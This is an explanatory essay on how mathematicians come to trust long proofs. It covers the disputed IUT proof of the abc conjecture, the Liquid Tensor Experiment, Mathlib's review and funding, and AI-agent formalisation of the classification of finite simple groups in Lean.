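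She can't follow the arguments, but she can see how the two sides respond to each other. That helps her only so much, because Mochizuki has answered his critics at great length and a layperson can't judge whether his answers are good. It helps more to know that LANA sent him specific questions, discussed his replies, and still could not write down a proof of the step.

The journal's verdict is less persuasive because of the interests described above. Scholze and Stix had much less to gain when they went to Kyoto, although they now have a public position to defend too.

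Counting experts would be misleading on both sides. If most of the people who endorse the proof learned it from Mochizuki, they might well have endorsed it even if it were wrong. Many of the doubters have never studied the theory and are relying on Scholze and Stix, so their opinions also add little evidence. More useful evidence comes from people whose opinions differ from what their contacts would lead one to expect. For example, Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* comes from someone who visited Mochizuki several times, attended conferences on IUT, and spent a few years trying to make sense of it before agreeing with the basic criticisms.

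The teacher should probably regard the abc conjecture as unproved. She has less reason to believe that Mochizuki's approach can never work, since that is harder to establish and fewer people have done the reading needed to judge it.

### Attempts to formalise the proof

Formalisation looks like an obvious way to settle the dispute. A referee can be persuaded that two things are "essentially" the same, but an author using a proof assistant has to state in what sense they are the same and prove it. Much of the IUT dispute is about the word "essentially". LANA notes, for instance, that Mochizuki describes two of his objects as "linked" when there is a structure-preserving match between them. But all objects of that type match in this way, so calling two of them linked conveys no information by itself. The same problem arises with two copies of the number line, where one can match x with x or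 with 11x. The whole disagreement over the hexagon is about factors of that kind.

Fumiharu Kato, now at ZEN University in Japan, began preparing LANA in autumn 2023. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists four other core members: the Lean experts Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, and Hoshi. The team met for "bootcamps" of about a week each, and at the first, in February 2025, ran into a difficulty they came to call the "wall". A year later, in San Diego, they traced it to the question of whether the two constructions agree. Topaz then wrote a skeleton of the argument in Lean up to that point, and Mochizuki's group sent back code intended to fill the gap.

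That code still contained many black boxes, meaning statements that it assumes without proof. A small example shows why this matters:

```
theorem skeleton (h : 17 + 18 = 36) : 35 = 36 :=
  h
```

Lean accepts this. It has checked that 35 equals 36 if 17 + 18 equals 36, and anyone can see that the assumption is false. In a long file about Hodge theaters, it may take a specialist to tell whether an assumption is harmless or restates the disputed step.

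Mochizuki is also working on his own formalisation. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and includes skeletal code for deriving Corollary 3.12 from a statement labelled 3.11.5. Even if that code were completed, 3.11.5 itself would still have to be proved.

In July 2026 LANA published an interim report that gave no verdict. Many members thought the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise, but not all agreed. According to ZEN University's account of the report, the team does not know whether it has found a real gap or has failed to understand the theory deeply enough. Nobody appears to have announced a complete formalisation since.

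LANA is more independent of Mochizuki than the journal was, though not entirely. Hoshi took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side and collaborates on Mochizuki's own Lean project. His presence makes it harder to accuse the team of ignorance, but may also make a unanimous negative verdict less likely. One of LANA's funders, Nobuo Kawakami, announced a one-million-dollar prize in 2023 for a peer-reviewed paper demonstrating an essential flaw in IUT, so it is hard to say which result he would prefer. Outsiders can't yet repeat the team's work with confidence. The interim report says in one place that LANA released its Lean code on 17 July, and in another that it decided not to publish the code.

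### If the formalisation succeeds or stalls

A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would settle whether the conjecture is true. The formal statement would need only whole numbers, primes and the inequality given earlier, so thousands of mathematicians could confirm that it expresses the conjecture correctly. They would not need to understand Hodge theaters, because an odd definition in the middle of a proof cannot make the kernel accept a false conclusion. A formal proof of Corollary 3.12 alone would be less conclusive, because its statement depends on Mochizuki's definitions and specialists would have to agree that the code expresses them correctly.

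If the work stalls, both sides can explain the failure. Critics can say that nobody can formalise an argument that doesn't exist. Mochizuki's supporters can say that the team simplified too much, as they said of Scholze and Stix. They can cite LANA's report, in which the team replaces one of Mochizuki's central objects with a "nearly equivalent substitute" and admits that no simplification is completely harmless. Even a formal proof that the two constructions never agree might only shift the dispute to whether LANA had defined them properly.

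People already disagree about what LANA has found. In *Various and Sundry* (2026), Woit wrote that the team had located a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, and that the journal's refereeing had therefore failed. A commenter, Wolfgang Keller, objected that LANA's diagnosis differs from theirs. Keller is right that the diagnoses differ, but under either one, the published proof still lacks a required step. Woit called his view a non-expert opinion and added that he had stopped checking such opinions with specialists because they told him the subject was a waste of time.

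Someone might also fill the gap with a new idea, or prove the abc conjecture by an unrelated method. Mathematicians could then agree that the conjecture is true and keep arguing about whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

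## The Liquid Tensor Experiment and the spread of proof assistants

Two years after telling Mochizuki that his proof had a gap, Peter Scholze asked for help checking a proof of his own. He was not certain it was right, and he doubted that anyone else had read it closely. Volunteers spent a year and a half rewriting it in Lean, a proof assistant. Few research mathematicians used proof assistants then. Vladimir Voevodsky had pushed for them after he learned that a respected author's mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

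### Voevodsky's mistakes

Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, helped to create motivic cohomology, which brings methods from the study of shapes into algebra. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalls that Spencer Bloch published the field's groundbreaking paper in 1986, and that Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the first lemma. Fixing it turned one paragraph into 30 pages. The correction did not appear until 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

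Voevodsky and his collaborators avoided the faulty lemma by relying on a paper he had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied that paper in seminars and built on it. In 1999–2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky learned only then that a key lemma in the paper could not be saved as he had stated it. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published the correction in 2006.

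Voevodsky thought this happened because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. The referees whom Greiffenhagen interviewed described a similar habit. Several seminars had read the paper, but if all of them trusted Voevodsky on the same lemma, their readings gave little more assurance than one would have.

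Voevodsky's other mistake lasted longer. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a result that Carlos Simpson contradicted with a counterexample in 1998. Simpson could not say which step of their proof failed, so it was unclear who was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two men publicly, and Voevodsky attributed this partly to their reputations. He believed he was right until the autumn of 2013.

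Around 2000 he wanted to work on even more intricate mathematics, but wondered who would catch his errors when much simpler ones took years to surface. He estimated that a mathematician's work is 5% insight and 95% self-verification, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*. He decided that computers were the only long-term solution, but could not find a practical proof assistant. He turned to formalisation in 2002 and worked on it for the rest of his life, according to the obituary *In Memoriam* (2018).

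### Scholze's theorem

Scholze and Dustin Clausen want to rebuild part of the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians normally use topological spaces to describe which points lie close together. Scholze and Clausen would replace them with condensed sets, which describe a space by how a kind of dust maps into it. Scholze's example is the decimals taught at school. Every number from 0 to 1 can be written as an endless string of digits, and the strings alone are dust. They become a continuous line once we treat some strings, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, as the same number.

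Mathematicians do this because algebra works badly with topological spaces. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual sense of nearness, or none at all, so that every number is isolated. These two spaces are very different, but matching each number with itself pairs them off exactly, with nothing left over, so the usual algebraic tests can't distinguish them. With condensed sets, the difference between them becomes an object that mathematicians can calculate with.

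The first version of the theory worked well for some number systems but reduced the real numbers to zero. To bring them back, Scholze and Clausen needed a theorem that says

Ext^i(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here V is a space with an unusual measure of length, and M is a space of ways to spread weight over a dust-like set of points. Ext¹ records the ways to join M and V into a larger object other than setting them side by side, and the higher Ext groups record subtler versions of the same thing. The theorem is that all these groups are zero, so there are no other ways to join M and V.

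The unusual lengths make this hard. In one version, the point (x, y) has length √|x| + √|y|. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but the point halfway between them has length about 1.41, so the set of points with length at most 1 curves inwards between its corners. This means the set is not convex, and many standard arguments need convexity.

Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week in July 2019, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*. He didn't write it down until November. A year later he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, whether Lean could check it.

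Buzzard passed the question to Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg. Commelin thought Scholze's name on such a project would boost Lean enormously. But he worried that he might spend two years on it and then hear, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it." He asked Scholze to say publicly why the check mattered.

In *Liquid tensor experiment*, published on Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020, Scholze replied that the theorem might be his most important to date and that being 99.9% sure was not enough. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and every study group he knew of had stopped short of this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also warned that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for a false solution in selection exams for the mathematical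 olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once approved his proof of a well-known conjecture before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

Scholze was saying that credentials and track record were, in this case, poor substitutes for having someone read the proof, even though anyone relying on them would have accepted the theorem at once.

### Dividing up the proof

Commelin started with Theorem 9.4, the technical step Scholze was worried about. He needed a month just to write its statement in Lean. He then opened the project to volunteers, and about 15 people contributed to this first half.

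They worked from a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof that mathematicians could follow without knowing Lean. It included a diagram of which steps depended on which. Commelin posted pieces of the proof on the Lean community's discussion board, and people picked those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on a result called Gordan's lemma because it was close to his own field. Scholze answered questions throughout.

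Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain why this worked. The team first stated each lemma exactly. They could then use it elsewhere before anyone had proved it, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof and keeps track of what remains to be proved. A reader of an ordinary paper organised like this would have to watch for circular reasoning, but Lean rules it out. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2022), contributors also didn't need to understand the big picture, since the software ensured that the parts fitted together.

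### What the check found

Commelin completed Theorem 9.4 at 1:10 a.m. on 29 May 2021. In comments quoted in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023), Scholze said he had no remaining doubts about the main proof. The original argument was correct apart from small slips. One of them, a subtle point about lengths, had him "sweating a little bit" for a day, and another concerned a condition in a lemma. Both needed only minor changes, but he said they were just the kind of oversight he had feared, because the proof might have collapsed if certain constants had been very different from what he claimed.

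Scholze also learned why his proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he didn't understand why an argument about the real numbers had to go through a more complicated number system. Gordan's lemma is about convex shapes, and watching the team formalise it made him realise that the detour turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. He named the computer and Commelin when asked who now understood the proof besides its authors.

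Deriving the full theorem from Theorem 9.4 took another year. The team finished on 14 July 2022, and Ben Toner, commenting on Commelin's *blogpost* (2022), counted 90,967 lines of code.

In this second half, the team faced the problem of checking that the formal statement matched the original. The Kepler project's statement was short enough for any mathematician to compare with the original. Here the statement rests on more than 1,000 definitions, and Commelin says that checking them all by hand is unrealistic. The team instead wrote five short files of examples, each showing that one object in the statement behaves as mathematicians expect. Commelin calls this "abduc(k)tive" reasoning: if it looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck. The examples are good evidence that the statement is correct, but they don't provide the certainty that the kernel gives about the proof.

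Scholze agreed that checking the definitions was not feasible. Watching the team go through his manuscript line by line and catch small slips had radically changed his confidence. He said the second half had added nothing to it, though he joked that he was already at 100%. So the theorem's own author relied less on the finished formal proof than on having seen careful people do the work. Outsiders did not see that work, so they have to take more on trust about the definitions than he did.

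### Why adoption was slow

The experiment was fast by the standards of the time. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists the dates of several earlier projects. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives rough sizes for two of them, the four-colour theorem and the odd order theorem (a result about finite groups).

| Theorem | Software | Started | Time taken | Approximate lines of code |
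|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour | Coq | 2000 | 5 years | 150,000 |
| Kepler | HOL Light, Isabelle | 2003 | 11 years | 500,000 |
| Odd order | Coq | 2006 | 6 years | 150,000 |
| Liquid vector spaces | Lean | 2020 | 1.5 years | 91,000 |

Line counts from different systems are not strictly comparable, but each of these projects took experts years of work on theorems that most mathematicians already believed. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one, in his Computational Complexity post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A commenter put it at around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines.

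Before formalising a modern theorem, people also had to write any missing definitions of the objects in it and of the objects those depended on. Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot spent a whole project defining perfectoid spaces, an earlier invention of Scholze's, to show that Lean could handle them. Early versions of Lean also kept changing in ways that broke older code.

Academic careers gave people little reason to do this work. The Sloan Foundation, explaining its support for Lean, noted that the usual academic structures and incentives suit it badly. Commelin's fear that it would be met with indifference was reasonable, and it took a public statement from a Fields medallist to overcome it. A less famous author with the same doubts would have had trouble finding 15 volunteers.

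### Mathlib

The missing definitions mattered less as Mathlib grew. Users of Lean began Mathlib, its shared library, in 2017. Once somebody has added a definition or a theorem, everyone else can use it. Brasca counted 99,058 theorems and 275 contributors in September 2022 (*Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2022). By 2025 there were 230,000 theorems and 650 contributors (Rothgang, *Growing mathlib*). The library now has more than two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate study.

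Mathlib's definitions matter for trust as well as convenience. If Mathlib defined prime numbers wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of a theorem that wasn't really about primes. Someone would soon notice, because familiar theorems about primes would fail. But a definition that only one project has ever used hasn't been tested this way, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed, as mistakes can in papers that nobody builds on.

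### When AI began to write the code

Autoformalisation removed most of the labour. AI companies had been training systems on Lean for some time, because Lean's kernel can check proofs without a human marker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained this way, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematical discovery, says that translating whole research papers into Lean only "began to work in earnest this year". In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

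The change was just as abrupt for ordinary mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he was probably the worst student in a Lean course he took in autumn 2025. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using language models to formalise their papers, and within a month they had formalised two. More than a dozen people in his research community have since verified papers of their own. He estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that the AI had formalised his results correctly.

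Taylor lets the AI work almost alone when he wants a quick check that a theorem is right. For larger projects, he guides the definitions and statements himself. He also uses Lean while he is writing. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end, and checking some of them in Lean along the way lets him take bigger risks with the rest.

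Taylor's ten hours are encouraging for the schoolteacher, because they suggest that many more people could check a formal statement than could write the proof. But Taylor was checking his own papers, so he already knew what the theorems were supposed to state, which a stranger would not. A commenter on Fortnow's post warned that people who don't know Lean cannot tell what the AI has formalised for them, because there are many easy ways to get a definition wrong.

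### Should everything be formalised?

By October 2026 some AI enthusiasts were calling for people to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible. Seven Lean experts, including Buzzard, Commelin and Topaz, replied in a blog post. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but expresses deep concern about the hurry.

They argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing in higher dimensions that another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded it. Buzzard likewise intends to finish his own formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though Claude has produced 13 million lines on it. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so in their view formalising them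 was useful only if mathematicians could learn from the code or build with it. They fear that a rush would produce libraries nobody wants and discourage people from doing the work properly. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) similarly argues that mathematics will be better off if people learn Lean and make it their own.

The seven also argue for formalising nearly everything, provided people do it well. With a comprehensive library, AI systems could check each step in Lean as they worked and discard bad reasoning at once. Mathematicians could explore generalisations and connections between fields that are hard to see on paper.

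Part of the seven's complaint doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. For that purpose, thirteen million ugly lines are as good as an elegant proof if the kernel accepts them and the statement is right. The seven concede something like this about OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, where the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version did a lot to convince people. Their argument is stronger for definitions, because later theorems will rely on the definitions in a hastily written library, and few people will go back to check them.

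They also have a stake in the answer. Six of the seven help to run Mathlib, and four of those six have paid jobs at organisations that develop Lean or Mathlib. That is a reason to discount their view a little, but they also know best what problems bad code causes.

### Who reviews Mathlib

A maintainer must approve every addition to Mathlib. There were eleven maintainers when *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) appeared, and six months later *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) reported that the library's growth was threatening to overwhelm them. The Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* now lists 28. Existing maintainers invite new ones, and each serves a two-year term that normally renews. Most have research-level knowledge of some field, but 28 people cannot include a specialist in every branch of mathematics.

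Software does some of the routine checking. Baanen and colleagues describe "linters", programs that flag common mistakes and bad style. One prototype warns about subtraction of counting numbers, which can mislead because 3 − 5 equals 0. People still have to judge whether a definition is right. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for the year from October 2025 called the review queue the main limit on the library's growth. About 300 contributions were waiting, typically for around two weeks.

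The Mathlib Initiative, a programme of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, exists largely to shorten that queue. It hires professional reviewers because volunteers could not keep up. Commelin directs the initiative, where five of the 28 maintainers work. Three others work for the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops Lean. Two more are at AI companies, Google DeepMind and Harmonic, and the other 18 are mostly at universities.

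A few donors pay for much of this. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in 2025, which the two organisations split equally. The Simons Foundation reports that its international arm gave $5 million to Lean FRO, and that the billionaire Charles Hoskinson had earlier given $20 million for a Lean centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies with an interest in Lean have also donated. Lean FRO's *About* records a donation from Harmonic in February 2026 and one from Amazon in July, the largest it has received. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, leads Lean FRO and also works for Amazon.

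Harmonic therefore sells AI that proves theorems in Lean, gives money to the people who develop Lean, and employs one of the 28 people who approve additions to its library, Mathlib. There is no sign that this has led to a bad decision. Donations cannot make the kernel accept a false step, and anyone can inspect Mathlib. A company's influence would more plausibly affect what gets built and whose contributions get reviewed first. It could also make maintainers slower to criticise the company's formal proofs in public, although employees of both nonprofits signed the October post, which was blunt about OpenAI and Anthropic.

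The harder problem may be that AI systems can now write Lean much faster than 28 people can read it. Tau Ceti, a library launched in July 2026, accepts AI-written mathematics that builds on Mathlib. People decide what it should cover, and AI systems review the contributions against published criteria. This removes the queue for human review, but if the reviewers resemble the systems that wrote the code, they may well overlook the same bad definitions.

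## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof that few living people know

The classification of finite simple groups has the longest proof in mathematics, and nobody appears to have read all of it. The proof's chief organiser declared it finished in 1983, but one of the largest parts was missing until group theorists supplied it in 2004. In October 2026 an AI company announced that its agents had rewritten the whole proof in Lean. Readers who trust Lean can now focus mainly on checking a few thousand lines of definitions rather than 15,000 pages of argument.

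### What the theorem claims

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be undone by one in the collection. The six rotations that leave a regular hexagon looking the same form a group. Suppose we pair each rotation with the one half a turn away. When we combine two rotations, the pair containing the result depends only on which pairs the two rotations came from. In this sense the group breaks into a group of three (the pairs) and a group of two (the choice within a pair).

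The five rotations of a regular pentagon don't break up like this, because 5 is prime. A group is simple if it has more than one member and the only such sortings put all members in one class or each member in its own. Textbooks equivalently define simple groups using normal subgroups. A normal subgroup is the class that contains the "do nothing" transformation in such a sorting, and a simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and "do nothing" alone.

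The Klein Project's *The enormous theorem* compares simple groups to prime numbers, because every finite group is built from simple groups. The comparison is loose. The same simple groups can be combined to make different groups, and a simple group need not have a prime number of members, as with the group formed by the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron.

The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) sets out as follows:

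- the cyclic groups with a prime number of members, such as the pentagon's rotations
- the alternating groups, which contain half of the possible shuffles of five or more objects
- sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", constructed over finite number systems
- 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ members.

Finding these groups was hard, but most of the proof is about showing that there are no others. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed doing this with involutions, which are transformations that cancel themselves out when done twice. The centraliser of an involution consists of the group's members that give the same result whether done before or after it. Brauer wanted to identify a simple group from the centralisers of its involutions. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group outside the first family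 has an even number of members, and so contains an involution. Group theorists could then take any supposed missing group, examine the centraliser of one of its involutions, and try to show that the group was already on the list.

### The quasithin gap

Estimates of the proof's length differ because it is scattered over so many articles. Scientific American gives 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors but notes that some people estimate closer to 10,000. *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) says most of the results appeared between 1955 and 1983. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, called it the "Thirty Years' War".

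Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification was complete. According to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*, he had been misinformed about the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble the smaller groups of Lie type over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written some 800 pages on them, but the manuscript was incomplete and he never published it.

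Specialists knew about this, though they did not always call it a gap. The well-known mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre said in a 2003 interview that he had argued with them about it for years. They would tell him that nothing was missing and somebody just had to write up the proof, but he considered that a gap. In 2001 the group theorist Ronald Solomon predicted in print that a proof would come out that year or the next, and Serge Lang phoned to scold him for announcing when a theorem would be proved.

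Meanwhile, mathematicians in other fields were using the classification in their own proofs, which could have failed if the quasithin case had included an unknown group. *The Classification*, on the mathematician Mark Ronan's website, records a similar worry about the whole programme, that someone who never really believed a particular group existed might have "disproved" it by mistake.

Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually took on the quasithin case. They spent seven years on it, according to Elwes in *An enormous theorem*, and published 1,221 pages in two volumes in November 2004. They found no new groups. Aschbacher wrote that, as far as he knew, this closed the last gap, so for the moment people could regard the classification as a theorem. It had been announced 21 years earlier, and he had good reason to be cautious.

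### A second proof

In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher says that the proof was a bit controversial even in the 1980s because of its length and complexity. By then, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had started writing a second proof, in one place and in a single style. They wanted to finish while people who understood the first one were still alive. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Seven volumes had appeared by early 2018 and ten by 2023, and Inna Capdeboscq joined as an author of the later ones. The finished series may run to about 7,000 pages, half the length of the original.

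Rewriting the argument in order is a good way to catch missing steps, and a graduate student could in principle start at volume one. But the series is not an independent check, because someone who overlooked a problem in 1980 could easily overlook it again. Lyons and Solomon had helped prove the original theorem, and the series relies on Aschbacher and Smith for the quasithin groups.

Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also wrote a 350-page overview of the first proof. Scientific American describes the four celebrating the overview over dinner at Smith's house. They made up a good share of the people who knew the proof best.

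### Who knew the theorem?

If no single person has checked the proof, it is odd to say that anyone knows the theorem. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) argue that any good account of the theorem's standing has to be social and can't be reduced to what individual mathematicians have in their heads. They draw on the historian Alma Steingart's research into how the group theorists worked together. Hardwig had reached a similar choice with his example of a physics paper by 99 authors. Either the individual members of the community know the result vicariously, or only the community knows it.

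The quasithin gap makes both answers awkward for the years before 2004. A number theorist who cited the classification in 1990 was doing what Hardwig recommends, since she had good reason to think that the experts had good reasons. But for the quasithin groups, the experts' testimony rested on an unfinished manuscript. Her belief was true and sensible, yet it is hard to see how she, or the community, could have known the theorem.

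The community has had a much better claim since 2004. But besides members who can each vouch for a chapter, it needs someone to vouch that all the chapters exist and that together they cover every case. Gorenstein had done that job, and he made his 1983 mistake in doing it. He could make it without misreading any proof, just by believing what someone told him about the state of one. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker list the roles of trust and consensus among the reasons the classification interests historians.

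The community's knowledge also turned out to include a false step, which AI agents found in 2026.

### Twenty-four days

Axiom Math, a startup, released its formalisation on 26 October 2026. Its engineers and mathematicians spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of whom did mathematical work. One of the eight is Bhavik Mehta, who as a graduate student formalised Gordan's lemma for Scholze's project.

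The agents followed the first proof, starting from a plan based on 139 papers and books. They found many mistakes, mostly misprints, wrong table entries, or missing conditions. Axiom lists 34 deviations from the published record that are more noteworthy. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a different figure from the company, 96 errors in 47 papers, and describes them as minor and correctable.

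"Minor" undersells the worst of them, which concerned the unbalanced group theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains the term. For any group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of members, and let C(t) be the centraliser of an involution t. G is unbalanced if, for some t,

O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

The alternating group on seven objects is an example. Let t swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4. Rotating objects 5, 6 and 7 in a circle doesn't interfere with these swaps. The three rotations, including the one that moves nothing, form a normal subgroup of t's centraliser with an odd number of members. The whole group is simple and has an even number of members, so its own O(G) contains only "do nothing". The centraliser therefore has an odd normal subgroup that isn't normal in the whole group. Such subgroups obstruct Brauer's strategy,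 and the theorem lists the groups in which they can occur.

John Walter's published proof of the unbalanced group theorem, from 1986, depends on a false claim. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements. Axiom repaired the proof with Lyons and Solomon, using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. The unbalanced group theorem and the classification are both true.

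The false claim lasted 40 years, through the preparation of ten volumes of the second proof and the closing of what Aschbacher thought was the last gap, though his wording left room for another error. The specialists were right about the theorem, but mostly because they understood the subject well enough that errors in the proof could be repaired, as with the Kepler conjecture.

Axiom has a commercial interest in impressive results, and it chose which group theorists to consult. This matters little for the repair, because the counterexample is explicit, the company has published its new proof, and Lyons and Solomon have spent their careers on the subject. They would also have had some reason to prefer that the old proof was correct.

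### The 5,600 lines

People still have to check that Axiom's formal statement matches the classification theorem, which is unusually hard. Anyone who knows what a power is can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the classification names 26 sporadic groups, most of which were not in Mathlib.

The statement is in Tau Ceti, the library of AI-written Lean code. In November, Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He added that by far the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it.

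That argument is better than it looks, though it sounds circular. For example, the statement that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7 would be false if someone had typed 8 in place of 7, because 7 would be missing from the list. Lean would then reject any proof of it. The list has only four entries and must include all four primes, so none of the entries can be wrong.

The same reasoning works for the sporadic groups. Mathematicians have shown that 26 of them exist, that they all differ, and that none belongs to an infinite family. If Axiom's definitions of the families are right and each of its 26 sporadic entries describes exactly one group, those entries must be the 26 sporadic groups, because otherwise one would be missing and the statement would be false. At worst, two of them could have their names swapped. So a single wrong digit in the definition of the Monster would almost certainly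 have made the theorem unprovable.

This test would not catch a definition that is too broad. If someone had typed "or an odd number" in place of 7, Lean would accept a proof that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or an odd number, but the statement would be much less informative. In the worst case, one entry on Axiom's list might amount to "any finite simple group", which would make the theorem trivial. The infinite families are more at risk than the sporadic groups, because each family is supposed to cover many groups and a careless definition could cover too many. It might even include a sporadic group, and a mistake in that group's own entry could then go undetected.

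Nothing suggests that this happened. The agents followed the published argument closely enough to run into its errors, which they would hardly have needed to do to prove an empty statement. But the proof's success cannot rule it out, so Buzzard's remark is right about one kind of mistake and much less reassuring about the other.

A human reader would therefore not have to confirm every number in the definition of a sporadic group, since a wrong one would probably have made the proof fail. She would still need to look for loopholes, such as an entry that describes a property where it should describe a particular group. That should take much less time than checking all 5,600 lines, though she would need to know both Lean and group theory.

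The definitions behind the other half of the statement, "every finite simple group", could also be wrong. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives an example in which a library defines "prime" to mean a prime greater than 3. Lean would then accept a proof that every "prime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, although 2 and 3 don't. This is less of a concern for the classification, because Mathlib already has definitions of groups and simple groups that people have reviewed.

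### Has anyone checked since?

Quanta Magazine reported on 11 November that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalisations, and quoted Johan Commelin: "They have done impressive things." But Commelin does not mention the definitions in that quote, and Buzzard wrote his post a day later. Nobody appears to have announced a full human check by early December.

Axiom's definition of the Monster, at least, has now passed a separate test. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean*, Popov and Rastelli (2026) constructed the moonshine module, an object that connects the Monster to a function from number theory, without using Axiom's work. Mathematicians have long known that the module's symmetries form the Monster. Popov and Rastelli proved in Lean that the symmetry group of their module matches the Monster in Axiom's library. If Axiom had defined the wrong group, the two would have matched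 only if the module was wrong in a corresponding way.

This is strong evidence, with some reservations. AI agents also wrote all of the Lean code for the moonshine library, so the code in both projects may reflect some of the same habits. Popov and Rastelli think the real risk is "a true theorem about the wrong object", and they found a related problem in their own library. After an outside reviewer's report, they searched for theorems about things that cannot exist, which are true but uninformative. They put warnings on 97 of their formal statements, none of which was a main result.

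Guu made the same connection between the two libraries at about the same time but was less optimistic. He thinks they are too large for anyone to inspect quickly, and each update can change what a definition means. A reader will have to rely on maintainers who have checked them and can explain that work, and so still has the ordinary problem of deciding whom to trust.

The obvious way to check Axiom's definitions of the other sporadic groups is to compare them with somebody else's. By 2019, Floris van Doorn had stated the classification in Lean without proving it. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) defines most of the sporadic groups by a short set of rules for combining a few members. A month before Axiom's announcement, *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructed fifteen of the sporadic groups and proved how many members each one has. Höhn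 also points to another public project that covers fourteen, including two that his does not, J₁ and He. With the Monster, that makes 18 of the 26 sporadic groups.

Höhn mentions that, if the classification is true, the number of members is enough to identify a finite simple group, except for one isolated pair of groups and an infinite series of pairs of Lie type. None of these exceptions is sporadic, so someone could check one of Axiom's entries by proving in Lean that it is simple and has the right number of members, instead of comparing two long definitions line by line.

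Of these projects, only van Doorn's covers the remaining eight groups. One of the eight is the Lyons group, named after Richard Lyons, who helped Axiom with its repair, so it is easy to find at least one person who could check whether Axiom has defined the group correctly.

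## OpenAI's mathematics releases of 2026: nine readers, then 722 papers

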